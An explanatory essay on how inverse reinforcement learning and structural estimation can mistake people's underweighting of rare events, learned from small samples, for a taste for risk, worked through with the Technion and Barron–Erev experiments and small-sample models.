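# How preference learners mistake the underweighting of rare events for a taste for risk

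## Choices, beliefs and attitudes to risk

Suppose someone has used a computer for fifteen years without backing up the hard drive and has never lost a file. An observer trying to infer the person's values from this record alone cannot tell why they skip backups. They may know roughly how often drives fail, have weighed the loss against the chore of copying, and prefer to take the chance, which would be a liking for risk. Or they may have no real idea how often drives fail, and see no reason to bother because theirs have always worked. The files may also be worth little to them, which would be a fact about their values too. The right advice depends on the explanation, because someone who knowingly takes the chance already has what they want, while someone who doesn't know the failure rate might start making backups on learning it.

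A preference learner is any method that infers what someone values from the choices they make, such as inverse reinforcement learning in computer science or structural estimation in economics. These methods usually assume that the chooser knows the odds. People who have learned about a risk from experience often don't, and they tend to choose as if rare events hardly counted. A learner that assumes they knew the odds can explain these choices only by their tastes, so it will report a liking for risk (or a dislike of it, when the rare event is a good one) that they may not have.

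### A choice as beliefs times values

On paper, the standard theory of risky choice keeps the two readings apart. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, count the hard drive among the everyday decisions that people make without any summary of the outcomes or their likelihoods. In the theory they start from, a person attaches two numbers to each possible outcome x: a probability p, which is a belief, and a utility u(x), which is a value. Multiplying the two and adding up over the outcomes gives the option's expected utility:

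EU = Σ p · u(x)

The person chooses the option with the highest total. This total is the expected value, or average payoff, when u(x) = x.

One choice in their 2004 experiment can represent the backup problem. The options are losing 3 points for sure or taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32, with no loss otherwise. The sure loss represents the chore of making copies, and the loss of 32 represents the dead drive. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss, so a person who looks only at averages backs up.

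Such a person is risk-neutral. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. Expected utility locates these attitudes in the bend of u. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a power function for gains and its mirror image for losses, which in simplified form reads:

u(x) = x^α for gains, and u(x) = −(−x)^α for losses

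(They also multiplied every loss by a further factor, 2.25 for the median subject, because losses weigh more than equal gains. In a choice between two losses the factor scales both sides alike and leaves the ranking as it was.)

With α = 1, the function is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral. When α is below 1, each further dollar won adds less utility than the one before, so $100 is worth less than twice as much as $50. The person therefore prefers a sure $50 to a half chance of $100. More generally, the utility of a chance p of winning X is p^(1−α) times the utility of receiving pX for certain, and that factor is below 1 whenever α is.

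For losses, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing $100 is therefore less than twice as bad as losing $50, so the person prefers a 50% chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $50. Using the same exponent for gains and losses, a value below 1 means risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses, and a value above 1 reverses both. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject had an exponent of 0.88 for both, which makes the value function only slightly curved. Someone with that exponent who took probabilities at face value would value a 50% chance of $100 the same as about $45 for certain.

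### Decision weights

No single exponent fits how people choose when they know the odds. They tend to gamble on unlikely large gains and insure against unlikely losses, which implies α above 1. Yet they also tend to prefer a sure gain to a probable larger one, and to risk a probable large loss rather than accept a sure smaller one, which implies α below 1. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, first published in 1979, deals with this fourfold pattern by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which need not equal the outcome's probability.

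Researchers work out decision weights from choices. A weight measures how much an outcome moved the decision, and, as Hertwig and colleagues point out, it makes no claim about what the person would answer if somebody asked them for the odds. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory ties the weights to stated probabilities through a curve. For a gamble with one prize or one loss, and nothing otherwise, the weight is simply

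w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Their median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 10 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.19, a 10 percent chance of a loss about 0.17, and an 80 percent chance of a gain about 0.61. Plotted against probability, the curve for gains starts above the diagonal, crosses it at around one third, and stays below it until the two meet at certainty. A curve like this, which overweights rare events and underweights likely ones, is called inverse S-shaped. An S-shaped curve underweights rare events and overweights likely ones.

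The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25 percent chance of $150 and a 75 percent chance of $50, next to a column of seven sure amounts, and the student indicated for each amount whether they preferred it to the gamble. Twenty-two of the students showed the whole fourfold pattern. Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula reliable only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95, since people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. This limit matters for hard drives and most other real hazards, whose probabilities often lie below that range.

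With these median figures, the possible loss of 32 in the backup gamble has a disutility of about 3.6 and the sure loss of 3 has a disutility of about 2.6, so the typical student in that study should have accepted the sure loss. But the inverse S-shaped curve describes how people treat odds they know. Every student in the study read the probabilities off a screen, whereas the person with the hard drive never knew them.

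### Four ways of coming to know the odds

Experimenters have recreated both situations in the laboratory. *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, by Hertwig and Erev, describes four experimental setups that differ only in how people learn about the gambles. In three of them, the options are unlabeled buttons on a screen, and each click draws one outcome.

| Information regime | What the person sees | What the person knows when choosing |
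|---|---|---|
| Told | Every outcome with its probability | The whole gamble |
| Free sampling | As many free trial draws as they like, then one choice for real money | Which outcomes came up in their own draws, and how often |
| Feedback on the chosen option | The payoff of each choice, which they keep | A record of the options they tried, and little about the ones they avoided |
| Feedback on all options | The payoff of each choice, and what the other option would have paid | A record of every option, which is still only a sample |

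Choices in the first regime are decisions from description, and those in the other three are decisions from experience. Free sampling lets people explore the options without affecting their earnings, though it takes time and effort. When people get feedback only on the option they chose, trying an unfamiliar button also means risking a bad payoff, and someone who has had a bad draw may never try that button again. The fourth regime removes this problem. Even there, people have only observed frequencies to learn from, so an outcome they have not yet seen has effectively no influence on their choices.

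Real situations fit these categories loosely. The person with the hard drive is probably closest to the fourth, because a drive fails or keeps working whether or not a copy exists, but one drive over fifteen years gives very few draws. Hertwig and colleagues give another case, in which parents and their doctor get equivalent information in different ways. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis will read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after it. Their doctor may know the same figure and also remember a great many vaccinations after which nothing happened. If how they learned about the risk matters, the parents and doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on every number and care equally about the child.

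People choose as if rare events counted for more than their probabilities warrant when they read the odds, and for less when they learn from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found that this description–experience gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, and about 20 points where one of the two options was safe.

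The backup gamble is of that second kind, and its gap is wider still. Hertwig and colleagues showed it in writing to 25 students at the Technion in Haifa, and 36 percent chose to risk the 32 points. Another 25 students clicked on two buttons until they felt ready to decide, and 72 percent of them took the risk. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a short run of draws misses a rare outcome more often than it overcounts one. ("Rare" here means a probability of 0.2 or less, a line that Hertwig and colleagues admit to drawing somewhat arbitrarily.)

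### From choices back to values

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. It starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell posed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the task of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Economists were already doing something similar, called structural estimation. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at closely related mathematics from separate starting points.

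Nobody can run the problem backwards without assuming something about how values turn into choices. This assumption is the learner's behavioral model. Most algorithms, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), take the person to be either optimal or optimal with some noise. The usual form of the noise is the logit rule, which computer scientists also call softmax or Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between options A and B it gives the probability of choosing A as

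P(A) = exp(U(A)/σ) / [exp(U(A)/σ) + exp(U(B)/σ)]

Here U is the expected utility of an option and σ sets the amount of noise. When the two options are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. As σ shrinks toward zero, the person picks the better option nearly every time, and as it grows, the choice approaches a coin flip. In problems with many steps, U also includes what the action leads to later. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' models, the person always chooses what is best for them, and the apparent randomness comes from preferences that the observer cannot see. Some machine-learning models treat the randomness as error.

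The behavioral model also needs the probabilities inside U, so the learner has to decide whose probabilities to use. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual odds. Inverse reinforcement learning has mostly done the same. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes earlier work in its field as using the true dynamics (the real probabilities of what follows each action) and fitting the reward that makes the observed behavior most likely.

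The learner tries a set of values, uses the logit rule to compute how probable each recorded choice would be under them, multiplies those probabilities together, and keeps adjusting the values to increase the product. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published real-world use of this method, Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Assuming that drivers have correct beliefs may be fair for a commuter's usual roads, but it is less obviously fair for a road that closes twice a year.

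Some researchers now treat the assumption as a problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call it a big limitation that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human is approximately optimal, because the human may still be learning. In their example, a viewer tries several film genres before settling on thrillers, so the early choices are a poor guide to what the viewer likes.

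The backup gamble shows how the assumption affects an estimate of risk preference. If we treat each group of students as a single chooser, set σ to 1 and fix the probability of the large loss at its true value of 0.1, a risk-neutral chooser would take the gamble 45 percent of the time. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took it, which requires an α of about 1.04, or slight risk aversion for losses. Of those who sampled, 72 percent took it, which requires an α of about 0.75, or risk seeking. Both groups came from the same university and faced the same gamble, but α was the only parameter that could vary to fit their different choices. The choices alone can't settle which account is right, because leaving α at 1 and supposing that the students who sampled put the chance of the large loss at about 6.4 percent also gives 72 percent.

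## How a risk-neutral person comes to look risk-seeking

Nobody knows what the students who sampled the backup gamble valued. An invented person is easier to study because we can set the person's values in advance and then see what a preference learner infers about those values. This person is risk-neutral (α = 1) and must choose between losing 1 point for sure and a 5 percent chance of losing 20. Both options lose 1 point on average, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would not prefer either.

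The person knows that the sure loss is −1 but doesn't know the gamble's odds. Before choosing, they can try the gamble a few times without the outcomes counting. After n draws, they average the outcomes and take the gamble if the average is better than −1. They are risk-neutral and make no arithmetic mistakes, but they have seen only a few outcomes.

### Nine draws from one gamble

Suppose the person draws nine times. If the loss of 20 comes up at least once, the sampled average is −2.2 or worse, and they take the sure loss of one point. They gamble only if none of the nine draws is a loss, which has a probability of 0.95^9, or about 0.63. In a large group of such people, each making their own nine draws, about 63 percent will gamble.

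Now a learner gets the choices without the draws. It assumes that everyone knew about the 5 percent, and it uses the logit rule with the noise σ fixed at 1. The sure loss has a utility of −1 whatever α is, since 1 to any power is 1, and the gamble has a utility of −0.05 · 20^α. Under the logit rule, the difference between the two utilities must equal the logarithm of the odds of gambling:

1 − 0.05 · 20^α = ln(0.63/0.37) ≈ 0.53

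This gives 20^α ≈ 9.3, so α ≈ 0.75. (The backup gamble gave the same figure by coincidence.) Every person in the group actually has an α of 1. But if we read the estimate as a description of their values, it implies that losing 20 hurts them only about nine times as much as losing 1, and that they therefore like taking risks with losses.

Collecting more choices doesn't help. With a million people the share would still be 63 percent, and the learner would return 0.75 with a very small margin of error. The learner could recover the correct α from these same choices if it had a better account of what each person had seen.

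With gains instead of losses, the person can have 1 point for sure or a 5 percent chance of 20. Again 63 percent never see the 20 in nine draws, but now that makes the gamble look worthless, so they take the sure point and only 37 percent gamble. The learner solves 0.05 · 20^α − 1 = ln(0.37/0.63), which is the equation for losses with the signs reversed, and gets 0.75 again. For gains, an exponent below 1 means risk aversion.

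Together, the two estimates describe someone who is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, with the same exponent for both. Prospect theory's value function has this shape, and Tversky and Kahneman's median subject had an exponent of 0.88 in each case. That figure can't come from the error described here, because their students knew the odds. But an analyst who got 0.75 from our group would probably take it for a well-known human trait and not check it.

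The estimate of 0.75 depends on the noise setting and the stakes. The same 63 percent gives an α of 0.90 when σ is 0.5 and 0.95 when σ is 0.25. If σ stays at 1 but the choice is between losing 10 for sure and a 5 percent chance of losing 200, the estimate is 0.98. But if more than half of a group takes this gamble, the estimated exponent will be below 1 for any σ that allows a solution.

### Which way the error points

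A risk-neutral person who hasn't seen an option's rare bad outcome overestimates the option, chooses it, and looks risk-seeking. If the unseen outcome is a good one, the person underestimates the option, rejects it, and looks risk-averse.

This rule is the same for gains and losses, but the exponent falls on opposite sides of 1. For example, people might choose between 3 points for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4. Neither option can lose points, but the gamble has a rare bad outcome, a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. People who haven't experienced that outcome will gamble, and the learner has to fit their choices as a taste for risk in gains, which requires an exponent above 1.

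Wulff and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of prospect theory's fourfold pattern, which people tend to show when they read the odds. People who learn by sampling tend to pass up long shots at a large prize, run small risks of a large loss, gamble when a gain is likely, and accept a sure loss when the alternative is a probable larger one.

The rule depends on people taking their samples at face value, and it fails for a more suspicious person. Suppose the person knew from the start that the gamble could lose 20, but not how likely that was. One textbook method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates an unknown chance by adding one imaginary loss and one imaginary blank to the record. After nine blanks it puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 11, so the gamble appears to lose 1.8 on average. Everyone in the group would then decline it, and the learner would estimate the highest risk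 aversion its settings allow. The direction of the error therefore depends on how people reason from a record with no losses, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

### More draws do not shrink it smoothly

The table shows that the error does not fade steadily as the person takes more draws. It uses the same risk-neutral person and the same choice between losses, with σ still at 1.

| Draws from the gamble | Most losses the person can see and still gamble | Share who gamble | Exponent the learner infers |
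|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 77% | none fits |
| 9 | 0 | 63% | 0.75 |
| 19 | 0 | 38% | 1.14 |
| 21 | 1 | 72% | 0.11 |
| 39 | 1 | 41% | 1.10 |
| 41 | 2 | 66% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2 | 54% | 0.94 |

At five draws, more people gamble than any exponent can account for. Even with α at zero, where a loss of 20 is no worse than a loss of 1, the logit rule predicts that only 72 percent will gamble. As the draws increase to 19, more people run into the loss and the share of gamblers falls. It passes one half at around 14 draws, where the learner correctly infers risk neutrality by accident, and by 19 draws the learner infers slight risk aversion. At 21 draws, it infers an extreme taste for risk in the same risk-neutral person.

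The jumps occur because the number of losses is always a whole number. With 19 draws, one loss gives an average of −20/19, slightly worse than −1, which is enough to put the person off. With 21 draws, one loss gives −20/21, slightly better than −1, and the person tolerates it. (At exactly 20 draws, one loss makes a tie.) Similar but smaller jumps occur every 20 draws. The share eventually settles toward one half because the two options have the same expected value, but a learner that observes people after 39 draws and again after 41 would infer that their tastes had changed.

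People in a real population stop after different numbers of draws, which smooths out the jumps but doesn't cancel the error. If the people in our example were equally likely to stop after any number of draws from 1 to 19, 62 percent of them would gamble.

Behind all of this is a property of the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of seeing an event any particular number of times in n draws. When the event is rare, the distribution leans to one side. Its skewness, the usual measure of the lean, is

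(1 − 2p) / √(n · p · (1 − p))

For an event with a 5 percent chance, the skewness of the number of sightings is about 1.4 after nine draws and still about 0.6 after fifty. Positive skewness means that a few people see the event far too often, while a larger group see it a little too seldom. Hertwig and colleagues consider 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option whose rare outcome has a 10 percent chance. The expected number of sightings is two, and 285 people will see the outcome exactly twice. Another 392 will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more.

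Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, compare the chance of seeing a rare event too seldom with the chance of seeing it too often at several sample sizes. At a probability of 0.1, a person who draws 10 times is 9 percentage points more likely to see the event too seldom than too often. This gap falls to 7 points at 20 draws, 6 at 30 and 5 at 40. The decline is smooth across these four sample sizes, where the expected number of sightings is a whole number, but the figures vary unevenly in between. With 9 draws, 39 percent of people see the event less often than expected, and with 11 draws 70 percent do.

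The samples are right on average. *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, a book chapter by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues on the same research, gives the calculation for the 1,000 people and points out that their estimates of the probability would average exactly 10 percent. The same holds for our nine draws. The 63 percent who see no loss expect to lose nothing from the gamble, the other 37 percent expect to lose about 2.7 points on average, and the mean over everyone is the true figure of 1. If the learner had asked each person how large a sure loss they would accept to avoid the gamble and averaged the answers, it would have concluded correctly that the group was risk-neutral. But a choice records only whether the person's estimate fell above or below 1. Someone who thinks the gamble is slightly better than the sure loss makes the same choice as someone who thinks it carries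 no loss at all.

### What the wrong exponent costs

Suppose an assistant now buys protection on the person's behalf. It knows the true odds, and it has learned from past choices that α is 0.75. It comes across a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points. The fair price for removing this risk is 1 point, and a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would pay up to that. The assistant looks for the sure loss z that is exactly as bad as the risk:

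z^0.75 = 0.001 · 1,000^0.75

The answer is 0.10. If the protection costs 0.50, which is half its fair price, the assistant turns it down.

In general, the assistant will pay at most p^(1/α) · X to avoid a possible loss of X, while the fair price is p · X. With α at 0.75, the ratio of the first amount to the second is the cube root of p, so the mistake grows as the hazard gets rarer. The assistant would pay 0.37 for the original 5 percent chance of losing 20, 0.10 for the 1-in-1,000 hazard, and 0.01 for a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million, although the fair price is 1 in all three cases. With the milder α of 0.90 that came from the lower noise setting, it would pay about 0.45 for the 1-in-1,000 hazard, still less than half of what the person would want to spend.

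The same problem occurs in reverse with gains. If the person held a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 1,000 points, the assistant would sell it for anything above 0.10 points.

This is worse than the person's original mistake in one respect. The person skipped protection against a hazard they had faced nine times and knew little about. The assistant has better information and could have corrected them, but it applies their mistake to hazards they have never faced. The person cannot be relied on to notice, because if the loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each draw, they need 693 draws for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

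### The six choices at the Technion

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev's 2004 experiment at the Technion is a fair test of this model, because half the students learned about gambles in much the same way as the invented person. The backup gamble was one of six choices, and each of the 100 students faced three of the six. Fifty students read descriptions of the gambles. The other 50 could draw from both options for as long as they liked before making the one choice that counted. All the students received $4.50 for showing up and 2 cents for each point, so the largest prize, 32 points, was worth 64 cents.

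The median student who sampled made only 15 draws for each choice, about seven from each option. One student in the chapter was deciding between 3 points for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4. She drew the sure option seven times and got 3 every time, then drew the gamble eight times and got 4 seven times and 0 once. The gamble had averaged 3.5 points, so she took it.

The table shows the share of students who picked the option containing the rare event, and how many of the 25 samplers never saw that event.

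| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Told the odds | Sampled | Never saw the rare event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | getting 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% | 11 of 25 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | losing 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% | 10 of 25 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | losing 0 (good) | 72% | 44% | 2 of 25 |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | winning 32 (good) | 48% | 20% | 17 of 25 |
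| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | winning 4 (good) | 64% | 44% | 7 of 25 |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | winning 32 (good) | 64% | 12% | 19 of 25 |

All six differences match the direction rule's prediction. The samplers chose the option with the rare event more often than the readers did when that event was bad, and less often when it was good. The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and only the one for the 20 percent chance of 4 was not statistically significant.

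The learner from the worked example can also be fitted to the samplers' choices in the four problems with a sure option, again with the true odds and σ at 1. For gains, it estimates an exponent of about 1.7 from the 88 percent who gambled on winning 4, but about 0.5 from the 20 percent who gambled on winning 32. Even 0.5 doesn't quite fit, because no exponent can bring the predicted share below 24 percent. For losses, it estimates 0.75 from the backup gamble and about 1.03 from the chance of losing 4. The estimates of 1.7 and 0.75 imply risk seeking, and the other two imply risk aversion. Under expected utility, no single person could hold all these attitudes at once, but an analyst with data on only one kind of gamble would never find that out.

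What each student drew explains this more simply. Across the six choices, 44 percent of the samples didn't contain the rare event. When the missing event was bad, all 21 students took the option that could produce it, and when it was good, 2 out of 45 did. Among students who had seen the event at least once, about two thirds took that option when the event was bad and about half when it was good. The students chose when to stop sampling, so those who saw the event and those who didn't may have differed in patience, but chance alone determined which outcomes they drew.

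The samplers chose the option with the better true average only 44 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. But they chose the option with the better average in the outcomes they had actually seen 74 percent of the time. Most of them behaved roughly like our risk-neutral person, who chooses sensibly based on a sample that misrepresents the true odds.

That still leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained. Among students who drew the rare bad event at least as often as expected, half still chose the option with it. They may have given later draws more weight. The averages from the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of the choices, and those from the first half only 59 percent, though Hertwig and Pleskac report that later experiments found mixed evidence for this effect or none. Small, unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the description–experience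 gap in the studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, but some gap remained even when samples closely matched the true odds.

Hertwig and colleagues also tried to reproduce the samplers' choices without assuming that their tastes were different. In their model, a person keeps a running value for each option and moves it part of the way toward each new outcome. The researchers fixed the exponent at 0.88 and the extra weight on losses at 2.25, both estimated from Tversky and Kahneman's students, and fitted only the number that sets how quickly new outcomes displace old ones. The predicted shares had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, and the only large miss was the 80 percent chance of 4. Six data points are a thin test, but the result shows that the samplers' choices can be explained without supposing different tastes.

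Students playing for 64 cents may have little reason to look any longer. Hertwig and Pleskac mention an experiment in which raising the payoffs tenfold increased the median number of draws to 33. Across the 55 datasets Wulff and colleagues collected in which people chose how long to sample, the median was 20 draws, or 14 where one option was safe. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of the trials, and the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1 percent.

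### Small samples exaggerate differences

People who sample briefly also see a larger difference between the options' average payoffs than there is. Hertwig and Pleskac call this the amplification effect. Their example is the choice between 3 points for sure and a 10 percent chance of 32, where the true averages differ by only 0.2. Someone who draws seven times from each will quite often see seven 3s and seven 0s, so the averages differ by 3 points, 15 times the true difference. In the Technion data, the differences the students saw were larger than the true ones in 81 percent of the choices, and on average 10.8 times as large.

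A short proof shows that this has to happen on average. Let D be the true difference between the better and the worse option, and Y the difference in someone's sample. Over many samples Y averages out to D. But a person comparing the options notices the size of the gap, whichever way it points, and the size of a misleading gap counts as positive even though Y itself is negative. The average size of the gap is therefore

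E|Y| = D + 2 · P(Y < 0) · E(|Y| when Y < 0)

The added term is zero only if samples never make the worse option look better. It shrinks as the samples grow, and it is largest when the options are close together or their payoffs vary a lot, as they do with rare large losses. In our worked example the true difference is zero, but after nine draws a person sees an average gap of 1.26 points, which is more than the sure loss.

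Hertwig and Pleskac tested whether people feel the effect. They gave 265 students at Michigan State University 12 choices and asked them to rate the difficulty of each from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult). The median rating was 3 among students who read the true odds and 2 among those who sampled. Samplers who made 12 draws or fewer found the choices easier than those who made more. Their choices were also more lopsided, by 6 percentage points on average, although with only 12 problems that difference could be due to chance.

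Lopsided choices are a problem for a learner because the logit rule ties the share of people choosing an option to how much better it is. When nine blank draws make a person quite sure that the gamble carries no loss, the learner can explain the firm choice only by a large difference in utility or very little noise, and the person's actual values support neither. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people sample so little partly because an easy choice gives them a reason to stop, and also because sampling takes time and memory is limited. If they're right, people are most willing to stop after the samples that mislead them most.

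They also argue that small samples are less harmful than they sound. They simulated 1,000 random pairs of gambles and found that someone who made seven draws from each option and picked the one with the better record would choose correctly 81 percent of the time. That figure may not hold for rare events, because the probabilities in the simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so in most of the gambles neither outcome was rare. The Technion gambles all had rare events and options that were close in value, and the students chose correctly 44 percent of the time.

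### What averaging adds

In early experiments on decisions from experience, researchers pooled everyone's choices, as the learner in the worked example did, and inferred underweighting from what most people in a group chose. If a majority preferred $1 for sure to a 10 percent chance of $10, researchers said that people chose as if they underweighted the 10 percent.

Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, show how that inference can go wrong when each person has seen something different. Suppose everyone draws five times from an option with a 10 percent chance of a prize, and half of them see the prize once while the other half never see it. The prize rate in their samples is either 20 percent or 0, which averages to the correct 10 percent. Suppose also that each person overweights small probabilities, as in prospect theory's inverse S-shaped curve. With the curve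 that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains, a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 0.26 and a zero chance gets none, so the average weight is 0.13. Someone told the true 10 percent would give it 0.19. Pooling makes the overweighting look much weaker because the curve is steepest near zero and flattens toward 20 percent, so the average of its values at 0 and 20 percent is less than its value at 10 percent.

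Near certainty the curve bends the other way, so the artefact reverses. If half the group see a 90 percent chance as 80 percent and the other half see it as certain, their average weight is 0.80, compared with the 0.71 that the curve gives for 90 percent. In a pooled analysis, people who all have an inverse S-shaped curve can therefore seem to have something closer to an S-shaped one.

Aydogan and Gao conclude that pooled choices can seem to show underweighting where no individual underweights anything. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve, averaging the weights doesn't produce this, since the average of 0.13 is still above 0.10, but counting choices does. With five real draws, 59 percent of people never see the prize, and they will all prefer the $1. Because a majority turns down the gamble, the usual reading is that the group underweights the 10 percent. Yet those who saw the prize exactly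 once, who are most of the rest, gave it more weight than its share of their draws. When Aydogan and Gao had students draw every ball from an urn, so that everyone saw the true frequencies, the reversed curve didn't appear.

Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, object more generally to inferring preferences from what most people choose, because the majority's pattern may not be the pattern of any single member. They reanalyzed three experiments with a method that lets people's preferences differ. For each hypothesis about weighting, it lists the combinations of preferences that the hypothesis allows and checks how well they account for the choices. The data still favored overweighting in the told group and underweighting among the samplers. They measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more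 probable the data are under a hypothesis than under a rival, in this case one that placed no restrictions on the choices. For the Technion experiment the factor was around 300.

So letting tastes vary doesn't make the underweighting go away. But Regenwetter and Robinson measured it against the true probabilities. In their reply, *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, Hertwig and Pleskac object that this ignores differences in what people had seen, and that a choice which underweights the true probability may overweight the frequency in the person's own sample. They also point to the two later experiments in the reanalysis, where most people drew many more samples because the researchers raised the stakes or required 40 or 100 draws. The minimum Bayes factors in those experiments were about 100 and 10. The evidence for opposite weighting was weakest where people's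 samples came closest to the true probabilities, as one would expect if a good part of that evidence had come from the samples.

The 0.75 in our worked example arose the same way. Nobody in the example has that exponent or chooses as if they did. The group consists of 63 percent who expect to lose nothing by gambling and 37 percent who expect to lose more than 2 points. Fitting each person separately, the usual remedy for differences within a group, wouldn't help here. If each person relied on their own nine draws for several choices, the learner would find a large set of people who always gamble and a smaller set who never do. It would report one type that loves risk and another that avoids it, even though everyone is risk-neutral.

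## Why long experience does not remove the error

People who live with a risk for years see many more outcomes than the person in the worked example, who tried the gamble nine times and then chose once. But in the laboratory, a longer record mostly doesn't reduce the learner's error, because people who have seen hundreds of outcomes still choose as if they had seen only a few.

### Hundreds of choices

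Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, had people choose between two unlabeled buttons 200 or 400 times. After each choice, people saw the payoff from the button they chose but not from the other one. The table lists five of the problems. The exponents come from the learner in the previous section, which assumes the true odds and fixes σ at 1. The last column comes from a model explained below.

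| Sure option | Risky option | Risky choices | Exponent the learner infers | Risky choices predicted from five recalled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 10% chance of 32 | 28% | 0.75 (risk-averse) | 41% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 60% | 0.90 (risk-seeking) | 59% |
| Win 9 | 90% chance of 10 | 56% | 1.17 (risk-seeking) | 59% |
| Lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | 37% | 1.29 (risk-averse) | 41% |
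| Win 3 | 80% chance of 4 | 63% | 1.23 (risk-seeking) | 74% |

The exponents still follow the direction rule, and people look risk-seeking when the gamble's rare outcome is bad. The 60 percent in the second row, for the backup gamble, lies between the shares for the Technion students who sampled briefly and those who read the odds.

Perhaps many of these people had unrepresentative luck, or gave up on the risky button after an early loss. To check this, Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, returned to six of the problems and dropped everyone who had seen the rare event more than one standard deviation more or less often than its probability implied. About half the people remained, and in four of the six problems they chose much as the full group had. In the other two they picked the better option significantly more often, though still less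 than half the time.

### Five remembered outcomes

One explanation is that people remember a lot but consult very little of it. The small-sample model turns this into a procedure:

1. The person stores every outcome they have seen from each option.
2. Before each choice, they recall k stored outcomes from each option at random.
3. They average each handful and take the option with the higher average.
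4. They store the new outcome, and the next choice starts with a fresh handful.

In the choice between losing 1 for sure and a 5 percent chance of losing 20, a person with k = 5 decides from a random sample of five past outcomes. They gamble if none of the five is a loss, which happens about 77 percent of the time whether they have seen 50 outcomes or 50,000. Someone who averaged every outcome they had seen would eventually learn that both options lose 1 on average.

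The size of the loss hardly matters either. Any loss above 5 points spoils a handful of five, so the model predicts 77 percent whether the gamble risks 20 points or 2,000, although the larger gamble loses 100 points on average. (People probably recall a ruinous loss more easily than a blank, which the model ignores.)

The last column of the table shows what this procedure predicts for Barron and Erev's problems, with k = 5 and no taste for or against risk. The predictions are within 4 points of the observed share in three rows. In the other two, they overstate gambling by 11 to 13 points, perhaps because people who stopped pressing the risky button after a bad run couldn't see when it started paying again.

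With k = 1, the model reduces to the idea that people favor whichever option more often pays more. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, proposed this as a rule in its own right. In one of Barron and Erev's problems, a 25 percent chance of 3 competes with a 20 percent chance of 4. Each beats the other 20 percent of the time and otherwise they tie at zero, so the rule predicts no preference, and people's choices split 49 to 51. But someone who followed the rule strictly would always take a 90 percent chance of 10 over a sure 9, and people did so in only 56 percent of their choices. Samples of about five outcomes give shares in that range.

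### Recent outcomes or random ones

People may also neglect old outcomes because new ones crowd them out. A running-average model, of the kind that Hertwig and colleagues fitted to the Technion samplers, keeps only one number V for each option and updates it after each new outcome R:

V_new = V + η · (R − V)

With a constant learning rate η, V never settles, though it would settle at the true average if η shrank in the right way as outcomes accumulated. The latest outcome always has weight η, the one before it η(1 − η), and so on. This makes V about as reliable as a plain average of (2 − η)/η outcomes, which is five outcomes when η is one third.

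Suppose V for our gamble is near 0 when the loss of 20 occurs. V drops to about −6.7 and rises back above −1 only after five blanks in a row. If the person sees what both options pay, they gamble only when the last five outcomes were blank, which is again about 77 percent of the time. The two models therefore produce the same share of risky choices, and a preference learner makes the same mistake with both. The timing differs, since the running-average person avoids the gamble for five trials after a loss, while the small-sample person avoids it at scattered moments.

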